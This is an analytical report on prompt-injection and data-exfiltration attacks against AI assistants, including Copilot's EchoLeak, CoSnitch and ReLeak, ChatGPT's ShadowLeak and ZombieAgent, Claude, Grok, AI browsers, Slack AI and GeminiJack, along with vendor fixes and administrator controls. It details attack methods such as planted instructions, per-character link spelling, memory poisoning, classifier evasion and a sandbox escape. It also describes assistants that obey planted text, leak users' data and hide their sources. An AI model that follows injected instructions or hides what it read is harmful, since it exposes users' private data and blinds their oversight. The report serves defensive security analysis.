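OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026. A dot is a personal agent with its own cloud computer and browser, and it keeps working between conversations. It can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI launch material quoted in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026). It has context from ChatGPT's memory before the user connects anything, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Meta's competing agent, Muse, also acts through the accounts its user connects.

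When a dot has no assigned work, it reads the connected apps and looks for ways to help. OpenAI limits it to read-only tools for this. In one early tester's example, a dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved.

The read-only limit prevents a dot from sending that invoice by itself, but the dot can still read a stranger's email alongside the user's private files, which meets two of Willison's three conditions before the user has asked for anything. Whether data can leave then depends on which outbound channels remain. A read-only tool may still have to send a query to an outside service, and planted text could influence that query. A dot could also carry something it read in the background into a later task where it has permission to act.

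Users choose which apps to connect and what a dot may do without asking, and they can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts. Dots can take more consequential actions now than at launch. Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) reports that they can sign in to websites through a password manager, and that Wallet, a feature that completes purchases in ChatGPT with the user's approval, is now also available to US Plus subscribers.

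OpenAI made Dots available to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December 2026. In Enterprise workspaces, an administrator had to enable Dots during a preview that ran until 18 November. Since then, Dots have been available by default unless the administrator opts out. Enterprise defaults are therefore cautious for many new apps but permissive for Dots, which can use those apps unprompted. Dots are still limited to the apps and accounts that the company allows.

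### Consumer and enterprise controls compared

The table covers the documented controls on personal ChatGPT accounts, including Dots, and on Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT Enterprise.

| | What the control does | Consumer | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data reach | Limits reach | Connected accounts, within the scopes granted, plus saved memories | What the employee can view, or what a shared connection can reach, minus content that an administrator excludes |
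| Who consents | Limits reach | The user | An administrator; for most ChatGPT apps, the employee then signs in too |
| Granularity | Limits reach; approval before writing also limits outward communication | By app or connected account, with several approval levels | By role, app, action, site, drive or label, depending on the product |
| Outbound limits | Limits outward communication | Approval before some actions; optional Lockdown Mode | In ChatGPT, controls on write actions and Lockdown Mode by role |
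| Logging | Only records | Conversation history, which the user can delete | In ChatGPT, conversations and app calls in compliance records |
| Who can switch a feature off | Limits reach and outward communication | The user, who can disconnect apps or pause a dot | The administrator, for everyone or, in ChatGPT Enterprise, by role; employees can disconnect their own accounts |

Enterprise customers have many more ways than individuals to limit what an assistant can access. The difference is smaller for outward communication, where both groups rely heavily on approvals and an optional mode. Individuals have fewer settings to get wrong, but they have nobody else to check them and may not realise how much a Gmail scope permits.

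### When Copilot ignored the confidential label

Help pages describe how a vendor intends a control to work, but a control can fail even without an attacker. In early 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential at companies whose data loss prevention (DLP) rules should have excluded them.

Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft described it in a service advisory, CW1226324, on 3 February. A "code issue" had allowed Copilot to pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected, according to Office365ITPros. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February and expected to finish by 24 February. The rule had therefore failed for at least 20 days at some customers, and possibly longer, because the fault may have begun before the first complaint.

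*Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* reports Microsoft's statement to Windows Report that the fault had not given anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This fits the known facts, because the user had written the emails and they were in the user's own folders. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies had "remained intact", which is harder to reconcile with its notice to administrators. In that notice, quoted by Willing in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*, Microsoft said that Copilot was "incorrectly" processing emails with a confidential label. Employees' access rights still worked, but the extra rule restricting the assistant failed.

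That extra rule matters most in an indirect prompt injection, where the employee's access rights give little protection. If Copilot had read an outsider's planted text in those weeks, the attack could have reached the confidential messages in the two folders, even though the company had excluded them. The outsider would still have needed an outbound channel to receive the messages.

The documentation described the rule correctly, so nobody could have learned of the fault by reading it. OpenAI advises administrators of its own product to test one permitted and one restricted item after each change to a content policy. Such a test can catch a broken rule, but only in the places the administrator checks. At an affected company, a test on a labelled message in the inbox would probably have passed while Copilot was still summarising the copy in the sender's Sent Items.

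## Reported attacks on consumer assistants

Customers discovered the fault in Copilot's label rule by using the product, but most other weaknesses in AI assistants become public through vulnerability reports. In these reports, a researcher explains how they got past a product's protections, usually on a test account, and gives the dates when they told the vendor and when the vendor fixed the flaw.

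Such a report can show that a route from private data to an outsider existed on a certain date, and so that no factor in the formula for expected loss was zero that day. It can't show how large the factors were, because the researcher chose the mailbox, the user's request and the planted text, and often rewrote the text many times before it worked. It also doesn't show whether anyone has used the route to steal from real people.

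The researchers often have commercial interests too. Varonis, Radware and Adversa AI, which found several of the flaws below, sell security products, and Brave makes a browser that competes with the ones it tested. These interests are a reason to be more skeptical of how they describe the flaws than of their demonstrations, several of which the vendors confirmed by fixing the flaw.

### CoSnitch

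Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the version of Microsoft's assistant for individuals. Its users can connect Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar and OneDrive, Microsoft's file store. The theft took one click:

1. The attacker sent the victim a link to Copilot's genuine website, with a prompt written into the web address.
2. The victim clicked, and Copilot opened in the browser session where the victim had already signed in. A link like this could normally only fill in the prompt box and leave the user to press Enter. An undocumented addition to the address made Copilot run the prompt as soon as the page loaded.
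3. Following the prompt, Copilot searched the connected accounts, encoded what it found and added the result to the address of a page on the attacker's server.
4. The prompt also told Copilot to summarise that page. To do so, Copilot requested the address, and the attacker's server logged it.

The task ran to the end even if the victim closed the tab immediately. In one test, Copilot retrieved the full text of an email that contained a password. Copilot fetches web pages all the time, so the request that carried the data out looked like its normal traffic.

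The attacker's text reached the model as if the user had typed it, so this was not an indirect prompt injection. Nobody had planted text in the victim's mail or on a page they were reading. Marking outside text, as Spotlighting does, would therefore have made no difference, and a model trained to put users' requests above text from tools would have followed the prompt, as intended. The first fault was that a web page submitted a prompt the user hadn't typed, which ordinary code can fix.

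Varonis found the undocumented addition by questioning Copilot. The researchers asked why a prompt could not run by itself and followed up on each refusal. While explaining why the trick would fail, Copilot named the setting and the protections meant to disable it. The researchers built the link as Copilot had described, and it worked.

Varonis also reported a separate way to plant instructions in Copilot's memory, using indirect prompt injection. A web page contained hidden text telling Copilot to store an instruction. When the user asked for a summary of the page, Copilot wrote a plausible one and saved the instruction, which then applied to every later conversation until the user found it in the memory settings and deleted it. Changing the password did not remove it. In one example, the researchers used a stored instruction to make Copilot treat a known software flaw as harmless. Varonis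 adds that a stored instruction could also make Copilot forward its answers, so data could keep leaking after a single visit to a web page.

Varonis told Microsoft about CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released a fix on 18 August 2026. In its advisory, Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 and recorded no exploitation. Varonis had seen none either. The advisory credits three people with reporting the flaw, only one of them from Varonis, so others outside the company probably found it too.

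Reports differed on which Copilot product was at risk. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) described the target as the enterprise product. But Varonis names Copilot Personal, and Microsoft's advisory lists only "Copilot Web". The United Nations University also said the attack did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Reports about Copilot have continued since the repair. On 5 December, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* that researchers had found three similar methods, together named ReLeak, that need no click.

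### ChatGPT's connectors

When Maria's assistant added a picture to her summary, her own browser sent the appointment to the stranger. A year before CoSnitch became public, Radware's *ShadowLeak* showed that ChatGPT could send a user's data out directly from OpenAI's servers. It concerns Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading web pages and connected accounts to write a report.

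The attacker sent an email that looked like a routine message about a company restructuring. It contained instructions for Deep Research to find an employee's name and home address elsewhere in the mailbox and look them up on the attacker's website. The attack took effect only when the user asked Deep Research to search the day's emails for information about a new employee. It then read the planted email alongside a genuine one from the personnel department, and opened a page on the attacker's website with the employee's details encoded in the URL.

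The request started in OpenAI's data centre, so neither a company's web filter nor the security software on the user's laptop could inspect it, and the user saw nothing. OpenAI already restricted the images that ChatGPT could display, but Radware found no comparable limit on the pages the agent could open.

Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests of the email's final wording, but does not say how many tests it ran. The agent recognised the first versions as malicious and refused them. Later versions got it to try the address, but it sometimes left out the personal details. The researchers asked the agent which tools it had and followed its actions through the reasoning it displayed. The request they typed as the user also closely matched the subject of the planted email. An attacker writing to a stranger would have to guess what that person would ask about, though he could send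 many emails.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. OpenAI confirmed receiving the report, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. Radware told the outlet that it had not seen anyone exploit the flaw.

OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address, so it could open a link only exactly as received. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the researchers got round this rule within weeks. Their email supplied a ready-made link for every letter and digit, and told ChatGPT to spell out the private data by opening the links in order. This did not break the rule because ChatGPT never altered an address. To keep the characters in sequence, the researchers made a separate set of links for each position. Ten characters would take 360 links, 36 for each position.

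ZombieAgent also used ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by blocking ChatGPT from using memory in a chat after it had used a connector, but ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use a connector. If the victim shared a file from the attacker with ChatGPT, text in the file made ChatGPT save two standing rules to its memory. The first was to look up a particular email from the attacker before answering any message and follow the instructions in it. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The victim had to share the file only once for the theft to continue in new chats.

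In another version, the email made ChatGPT send addresses from the victim's inbox to the attacker's server, which then emailed the same text to each address. The attack could therefore spread from one user to the people who had written to that user.

Radware reported these flaws on 26 September 2025. Four days later Bugcrowd, which handles such reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack, which is independent evidence that it worked. OpenAI released a fix on 16 December. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, the fix limited ChatGPT's ability to open links from emails.

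OpenAI's check of links against an index of public web addresses, which it explained the following month, protects more fully against Radware's trick. The attacker's 360 links would fail the check unless a crawler had already found them. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* adds that when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, it either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. This safeguard also covers page visits in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and searches in Deep Research.

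An attacker could still, in principle, leak some data by publishing a page for each letter, waiting for the crawler to index them all, and then having ChatGPT visit them in an order that spells out the data. On Embrace The Red, Rehberger suggests refusing to visit the same address twice in a session, or answering repeat visits from a stored copy. Either would make spelling harder, since most words repeat letters, though he notes that an attacker could still get small amounts of data out.

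### Claude's fetch rule

By September 2025, Anthropic had adopted a similar rule for Claude's page-fetching tool, which bars Claude from opening an address it has composed itself. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) summarises the rule as allowing only addresses that the user has typed or that Claude's search tool has returned. If a planted instruction tells Claude to attach the user's recent answers to an attacker's address and visit it, ordinary code blocks the visit regardless of the model's output. This would have stopped the last step of CoSnitch. In *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, Willison reported that the rule worked when he tested the newly released tool in the consumer Claude app against his own server.

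However, a third clause in the rule let Claude open links it found on pages it had already fetched. Without that clause, a user who pointed Claude to a contents page could not have had it read the linked chapters.

Ayush Paul used that clause in an attack published on 9 July 2026 as *The Memory Heist*. He built a website for an imaginary coffee shop and used it to tell Claude that AI assistants had to identify their user before they could continue. Claude was to do this by choosing letters from a list of links, each of which led to a page with another list. For a user named Maria, Claude would have followed the links for M, A, R, I and A in turn, leaving her name in the server's log. Each choice among 26 links reveals about 4.7 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 26), so short facts leak quickly, but a long email would take thousands of requests.

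Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer from Claude's memory of earlier conversations, so the attack needed no connected account. His site showed the planted text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the text hard for anyone else to notice.

Unlike Microsoft's label rule, this control worked as documented. Anthropic's developer documentation listed links from fetched pages among the permitted addresses and warned of a "residual risk". The mistake was to treat an address as safe because Claude had not written it. Whoever wrote the page could offer Claude a set of addresses and learn something from which one it chose.

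Anthropic closed the route by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had fetched. According to Willison, it paid Paul no reward, saying its staff had already identified the problem. In *The Read-Only Lie*, dyb notes that Claude's tool could only request pages, not send forms or messages. Paul's attack therefore shows that data can leave through a read-only tool, which is also a risk with dots.

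Anthropic's fix makes Claude somewhat less convenient to use, because someone who wants it to read a linked article now has to paste the article's address or hope that search returns it.

### Grok

In the summer of 2026, xAI, the maker of Grok, applied neither OpenAI's rule nor Anthropic's. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes a web page containing encrypted instructions, which a filter scanning for suspicious text could not read. When a user asked Grok to summarise the page, Grok decrypted the instructions with its code tool and followed them. It collected the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and everything the user had typed in that conversation. It then sent this data to the attacker by adding it to the attacker's web address and requesting that address. Grok did not warn the user or ask for confirmation.

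The data stolen in Adversa AI's demonstration came from the current conversation, not the user's whole archive, though the company's headline refers to stolen "chat histories". Such a theft can still be serious, because the user in the demonstration had been discussing a health matter before asking for the summary.

Adversa AI also argues that Grok treated the decrypted text as more trustworthy because it came from code Grok had just run. This would fit Ye and colleagues' finding that how models treat text depends on cues other than its label. However, Adversa AI did not examine the model's internals or compare encrypted instructions with plain ones.

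Cyber Security News reports that the attack succeeded in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts since June, and that decryption errors caused the failures. This is a rare but rough estimate of how often planted text works against a live consumer product. With 20 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, and xAI may have changed the product between June and August.

Adversa AI told xAI about the flaw on 3 June 2026 and could still reproduce the theft on 19 August. Ars Technica reported the next day that the attack still worked. xAI had acknowledged Adversa's report but had not said when it would fix the flaw.

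In 2024 Rehberger showed that planted text could make Grok leak a user's messages through an image address. After xAI made a change, he found a way around it, and three volunteers reproduced the leak on their first attempt. According to Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, xAI closed his ticket, saying the flaw had no practical impact. Between his two reports, xAI had begun to include the user's name, handle and region in the system prompt, so every successful attack could obtain at least those.

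### AI browsers

An AI browser has an assistant that can open pages, click and type in the browser where the user is signed in to other sites. If Gmail is open in one tab, the assistant can use it without the user connecting it through a consent screen. The same is true of the websites of the user's bank or employer.

In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib of Brave describe a prompt injection test they ran in July 2025 on Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. They hid an instruction behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. When a user reading the discussion clicked the button to summarise the page, Comet's assistant went to the user's Perplexity account page, read the email address there and asked Perplexity to send a one-time login code to it. The assistant then opened Gmail, where the user was already signed in, found the code, and posted the address and code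 as a reply to the comment. Anyone who read the reply in time could take over the Perplexity account.

Browsers have long enforced a *same-origin policy*, which prevents code from one site from reading another site's pages. The policy did not prevent this attack because no code from Reddit tried to read Gmail. The assistant opened Gmail itself, with the user's full rights. A rule about web addresses would not have been enough either, because the data left in a public comment under the user's own name.

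Perplexity introduced a first fix two days after Brave's report, but Brave found it incomplete. A second fix seemed to work in a test on 13 August, and Brave published its findings a week later. Brave then added a note that Perplexity had still not fully prevented this kind of attack. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying that the company had worked with Brave and fixed the vulnerability. Both statements can be true if Perplexity blocked the original demonstration but not its variants.

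In October 2025, a second report, Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, described other attacks. One hid instructions in an image as pale blue text on yellow. When a user took a screenshot and asked Comet about it, the assistant read the text and followed the instructions. Fellou, a browser from another company, partly resisted hidden text but followed instructions in visible text. The user did not have to request a summary, because Fellou passed a page to its model whenever the user asked it to go there. In Brave's demonstration, as Willison describes it, Fellou then opened Gmail, read the title of a recent email and sent it to the attacker's site. Willison could not tell from Brave's account whether either company had fixed its flaw.

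Brave calls the problem systemic, having found flaws in Comet, Fellou and Opera Neon. Three cases are enough to show that the problem isn't limited to one careless company, but too few to describe the whole category. Brave's reasoning supports the claim better than these cases do. A browser that combines the user's words and a stranger's web page in one prompt, then acts with all the user's logins, meets each of Willison's three conditions by design.

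Brave recommends that browsers keep the assistant separate from ordinary browsing and ask the user before actions such as sending an email. ChatGPT's cloud browser partly achieves this separation, since it holds only the sessions the user has opened in it. A user who signs in to every account there would lose that advantage.

### Consent and oversight on a personal account

Maria's consent to Gmail access lasts until she disconnects the account. CoSnitch, ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent all relied on this kind of lasting permission. Varonis stresses that neither Gmail nor OAuth, the standard behind Google's consent screen, was at fault. The user had authorised Copilot to read the mail, and no later step checked whether the user had asked for that particular search.

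Asking the user to approve every search would have interrupted CoSnitch, where the victim had requested nothing. It would have done little against ShadowLeak, because the user wanted Deep Research to read the mail and would have said yes. The unwanted step was the request to an unfamiliar website, so a useful approval prompt would have had to cover that request and show what it contained.

Disconnecting Gmail would not have protected the users in Paul's or Adversa AI's demonstrations, because Claude and Grok already had enough information about them in memory, account details and the conversation itself. Reprompt, another one-click flaw in Copilot, also exposed a user's name, location and details of past chats, according to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026). A thief gets less from these attacks than from a whole mailbox, but many more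 people are exposed because they need not have connected anything.

An assistant's memory can also store what an attacker writes. In Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, Rehberger gave Claude an image puzzle containing faint text that stated a false fact about the user, to show how an image can manipulate what Claude remembers. The false fact may reappear long after the user has closed the image.

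A company's administrator can turn off a connector for everyone or search the records of app calls after an incident, but an individual has to notice the theft on the screen. The security firm Check Point found another flaw in ChatGPT, which OpenAI has since repaired. Instructions hidden in a shared conversation made ChatGPT read the victim's Gmail while it answered an ordinary question. According to *Sikkerhedshul i ChatGPT* (Allan, 2026), the only visible sign was a small label reading "Talked to Gmail", which appeared after ChatGPT had already read the mail.

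Much of the advice in these reports depends on someone watching for attacks. Varonis tells security teams to review connectors and look for unusual access by Copilot, and tells individual users to read any prompt that a link has filled in before it runs. The victims of CoSnitch could not have done this, because the prompt ran as the page loaded. Radware points out that a business customer also could not have detected ShadowLeak from its own network traffic.

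For the same reason, the absence of known thefts is weak evidence that none took place. Varonis and Radware could report only what they had seen, and most victims would have had nothing to tell them. In its advisory on CoSnitch, Microsoft tells customers they don't need to do anything, which is correct for the flaw itself. But an instruction planted in a user's Copilot memory before 18 August may still be there, and the United Nations University advises users to review and reset that memory manually.

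## Reported attacks on enterprise assistants

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches an employee's inbox along with the company's files and chats, and anyone can email that inbox. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a startup that sold protection for AI products, found that one email from outside a company could make Copilot send internal data to the attacker. They called the flaw EchoLeak and published it in June, after Microsoft fixed it. Researchers have described comparable attacks on the workplace assistants of Slack, Google and Atlassian. In December 2026, the EchoLeak team published three more attacks on Copilot.

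### EchoLeak

The attacker needed an employee's email address but no account at the company. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attacker's email got past each of Microsoft's protections in turn.

Microsoft screens incoming text with classifiers trained to recognise indirect prompt injection, which it calls a cross-prompt injection attack. The researchers got past them by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the email's recipient and not mentioning AI or Copilot. Office emails often ask people to look something up or fill something in, so a classifier that blocked every such message would block ordinary work. Ravia considers malicious emails like this very hard, though not impossible, to detect, and adds that good training examples are scarce.

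Copilot then had to retrieve the email in response to an employee's question. Ravia assumes, for illustration, that Copilot uses a common retrieval method. In this method, a program turns each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A short email has one embedding, so only questions close to its subject would retrieve it. An attacker could research the company to guess what employees ask about, but would often guess wrong.

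Aim's researchers covered many subjects in one long email, which the search system would split into passages with separate embeddings. They wrote headings on everyday office matters, such as onboarding new staff and taking leave, and repeated the same instructions under each. They call this "RAG spraying", after retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for supplying a model with retrieved text.

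The researchers had considered a subtler method, altering characters at random to change the text's embedding while keeping it readable to the model. In a test on one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, on a scale where identical texts score 1. A phrase about greeting cards and another about the philosophy of science scored higher. But the researchers did not know which embedding model Copilot used, and the plain headings worked.

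Ravia says that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics but does not say how often. As a hypothetical example of why the layout matters, suppose an employee asks Copilot 20 questions a day and each heading matches 2% of them. An email with one heading has a 33% chance of being retrieved at least once that day. An email with ten headings that match different questions has a 99% chance.

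The attacker also did not know what secrets the company had, so the planted text told the model to take the most sensitive information in its context. That could include the earlier conversation, material that Copilot had retrieved from mail, files and Teams chats, and details loaded in advance, such as the user's name. Copilot retrieved all of this with the employee's own permissions, but the context is smaller than everything the employee can open. If Priya, the payroll employee, asked about parental leave, the salary file would be at risk only if Copilot had also retrieved it or she had discussed it earlier in the chat.

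The researchers used an image address to get the data out, as in the theft from Maria. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed links and images written in an alternative form of its formatting notation, which puts the address on a separate line. The remaining obstacle was the browser, which would load images for Copilot's page only from an allowlist of mostly Microsoft domains.

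The researchers searched the listed domains for a service that would pass a request on to another site. They found one in SharePoint, but the victim would have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site first. They then found a Teams URL that needed no invitation and would fetch any address it received. The browser requested the image from Teams, as the allowlist permitted, and a Teams server then requested the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data.

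The email also included an instruction to its "recipient" never to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons. Copilot left the email out of its list of sources, so the employee had nothing to trace the theft back to.

Microsoft took about five months to fix all this. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss said that Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. He thought part of the delay came from finding the right teams and explaining a new kind of flaw to them. Gruss also said that Copilot read the email while scanning mail in the background, but in Ravia's more detailed account, the employee's question triggers the retrieval. The attack still counts as zero-click because asking Copilot questions is ordinary use.

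Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, according to the vulnerability record in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The score reflects how easy the flaw is to exploit and how much damage it could do, not how often it has been exploited. Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), recorded no exploitation. Microsoft was in a good position to check, because the requests would have passed through its own Teams servers, but its statement to Fortune did not explain how it had checked. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call the flaw the first "real-world" zero-click exploit of its kind. It was real-world in the sense that the attack worked on a product in general use, but there are no known victims.

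### The idea of a scope violation

Ravia calls the central step of EchoLeak an "LLM scope violation", which he defines as instructions from an untrusted source making a model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. The email came from outside the company, so it should not have influenced what Copilot did with the company's files. The instructions in the email exceeded that scope by directing the model to pick out secrets from elsewhere in the context.

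Goldman explains the term, which is easy to misread, as tricking a model into reaching or exposing data beyond what it is authorised to handle. In EchoLeak, Copilot was authorised to read everything it read. The sender exceeded their own rights by using Copilot as a confused deputy.

Ravia accepts that EchoLeak is best classified as indirect prompt injection, but defends the narrower name "scope violation" by analogy with buffer overflows, a broad class of software flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Once programmers had a separate name for overflows in the stack, a region of memory, they could build a defence specific to them. Similarly, a guard against scope violations could check whether text from outside is directing the model to data from inside, without having to decide whether an email sounds malicious.

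Willison saw less novelty in EchoLeak, describing it as an extended variant of data thefts already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions are fair. Earlier attacks, including one on Bing Chat, had also combined private data, planted text and an outgoing image, but the Bing Chat attack required the user to have the attacker's page open. With EchoLeak, the attacker sent an unsolicited email, and the attack ran when the user later asked the assistant a suitable question.

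Like information-flow control, a guard against scope violations has to stop attacks without blocking the connections that employees want, such as looking up an order to answer a customer's email. Aim sold such a guard, but Ravia gives no figures for how many attacks it stops or how much legitimate work it interrupts.

### Could an administrator have prevented EchoLeak?

Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Microsoft's statements do not contradict this. When it said that customers did not need to take any action, it was referring to the repair, not to preventing the attack.

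The most direct defence would have been to stop Copilot from using email from outside the company. Microsoft added an entry for such a control to its public roadmap on 15 April 2025, about three months after Aim's discovery. Ferreira's *Controls for XPIA risk from external emails in Copilot Chat* reproduces the entry. The control would let administrators choose which emails Copilot could summarise, with "deterministic protection" against injection from unfamiliar domains. Microsoft planned a preview for May and a release for June. If Microsoft kept to that schedule, some customers may have had the setting in the last weeks before the repair, but nothing in the entry suggests that anyone had it in January.

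A company could also have encrypted its most sensitive files and withheld the EXTRACT right from employees. If that right worked then as Microsoft now documents it, Copilot could not have returned those files' contents to anyone, including an attacker. EchoLeak could still have taken everything else in Copilot's context. Rules that exclude labelled emails from Copilot's processing came too late. Microsoft announced them for preview in June 2025, and the preview covered only emails sent since the start of that year. Microsoft began the general release of its data loss prevention rules for labelled content in Copilot at the end of that June.

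Administrators had even less control over how data could leave. Microsoft set the list of domains from which Copilot's page could load images. A company could in principle have blocked the one Teams address on its own network, but it had no reason to suspect that address before Aim's discovery.

Aim's claim is therefore correct about the attack itself, if we set aside the option of not using Copilot. It would be too strong as a claim about losses, because a company that had restricted its most sensitive files would probably have lost less data.

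A fuller control over outside email arrived more than a year later. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a data loss prevention rule that stops Copilot from using mail from external domains in its answers. According to Microsoft's notice, reproduced in itelio's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, the rule is meant to reduce the risk of untrusted content influencing responses. Microsoft planned to roll it out between June and August 2026 but revised the timeline in July. The rule is off by default. If a sales team turns it on, Copilot can no longer tell them what a customer wrote in an email.

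### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim's researchers became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, the lab published Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026), which describes three further attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Like EchoLeak, all three began with an outside email that could stay unread until an employee's ordinary question made Copilot retrieve it. Copilot again used the employee's permissions to collect the data, but the data left by different routes.

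ReLeak also used an image. According to Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, the employee's browser loaded the image automatically, and Microsoft's Bing servers forwarded the data in its address to an outside server. Teams had played the same role in EchoLeak. Bing's domain was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, reported a flaw of that name in the same product. It used a similar channel but required a click.

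Another attack used files that Copilot wrote. Copilot can save its work as a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file in OneDrive or SharePoint, and the planted text made it put a link containing confidential data into such a file. Microsoft's servers process new files in the background, and in the researchers' tests this processing sent the data out one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, without anyone opening the file. An employee who noticed something odd in the answer and closed the chat would not have stopped the transfer.

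The remaining attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. These programs run in a sealed environment called a *sandbox*. According to Microsoft's documentation, no network traffic could enter or leave it, but the researchers broke out of the sandbox and sent data directly to an outside server. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, though Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

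The sandbox flaw is the most worrying of the three for anyone who relies on ordinary code to contain a model. Security engineers prefer sandboxes to training or classifiers because a sandbox is meant to work whatever the model writes. But a sandbox has to be built correctly, and customers could not have known from the documentation that this one was not.

The sandbox flaw was first scored 7.4 out of 10 for severity, later raised to 8.6. Antipov could not confirm public scores for the other two. Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the sandbox on 17 September, the generated files on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. The slowest fix took between 87 and 109 days, compared with five months for EchoLeak. Cato knew of no exploitation,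 according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

Turning on Microsoft's new rule on external email would probably have protected a company from all three attacks as Cato demonstrated them, because Copilot would not have used the planted message. Many companies would not have had that option, though, because Microsoft was still rolling the rule out when Cato was reporting the flaws.

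Cato's researchers had AI agents do much of the searching. The agents worked under human direction, writing test cases, analysing Copilot's refusals and adjusting the next attempt. Those refusals are evidence that Copilot's defences stopped some attempts, though the published accounts give no count. An attacker could automate the search in the same way.

### Slack AI

An attack on Slack AI in 2024 showed what a person already inside the organisation could do. Slack AI, an assistant in the workplace chat service Slack, answered employees' questions using messages they were allowed to read. These included messages in their own private channels and in all public channels, even those they had never joined.

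In August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor described an attack on Slack AI. The attacker, an ordinary member of the workspace, created a public channel and posted an instruction there. Another employee had stored an API key, a password that programs use, in a private channel that the attacker could not open. When that employee asked Slack AI for the key, it retrieved both the key and the attacker's instruction. It followed the instruction and displayed a link, presented as a way to log in again, whose address contained the key. If the employee clicked the link, the attacker received the key.

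Slack AI respected the permissions on both channels. The attacker never gained access to the private channel, but could post in a public one that the victim's assistant would read. Slack at first replied that members were supposed to be able to search public channels, which was true but did not address how the assistant combined public messages with private ones. After PromptArmor published its findings, Slack said it had deployed a patch and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

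The attack was harder to carry out than EchoLeak because the victim had to click and the attacker needed an account in the workspace. PromptArmor warned that attackers might no longer need an account, because Slack AI had just begun to read uploaded files and an employee might upload a document that an outsider had written. PromptArmor had finished its tests before that change and did not try this method.

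### GeminiJack

GeminiJack, an attack published by the security firm Noma Security in December 2025, required only a document from an outsider. It targeted Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for searching a company's data. A company connects the assistant to sources such as Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Docs, and employees can then search them all with one question.

The attacker hid instructions in a Google document and shared it with someone at the company. A calendar invitation or an email would also have worked. When an employee later ran a routine search, such as one for budget documents, Gemini retrieved the attacker's document among the results. The hidden instructions told Gemini to search the connected sources for sensitive terms and put what it found into an image address. When the employee's browser loaded the image, it sent that information to the attacker.

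The search could reach only the sources that the company had connected, so a company that had connected only a document store could not have lost mail this way. Connecting everything, as the product encourages, exposed more data to the search. Google fixed the flaw by separating Gemini Enterprise from a related product, Vertex AI Search, and changing how both worked with their retrieval systems, which was a larger change than removing one image address from a list.

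### Atlassian Rovo

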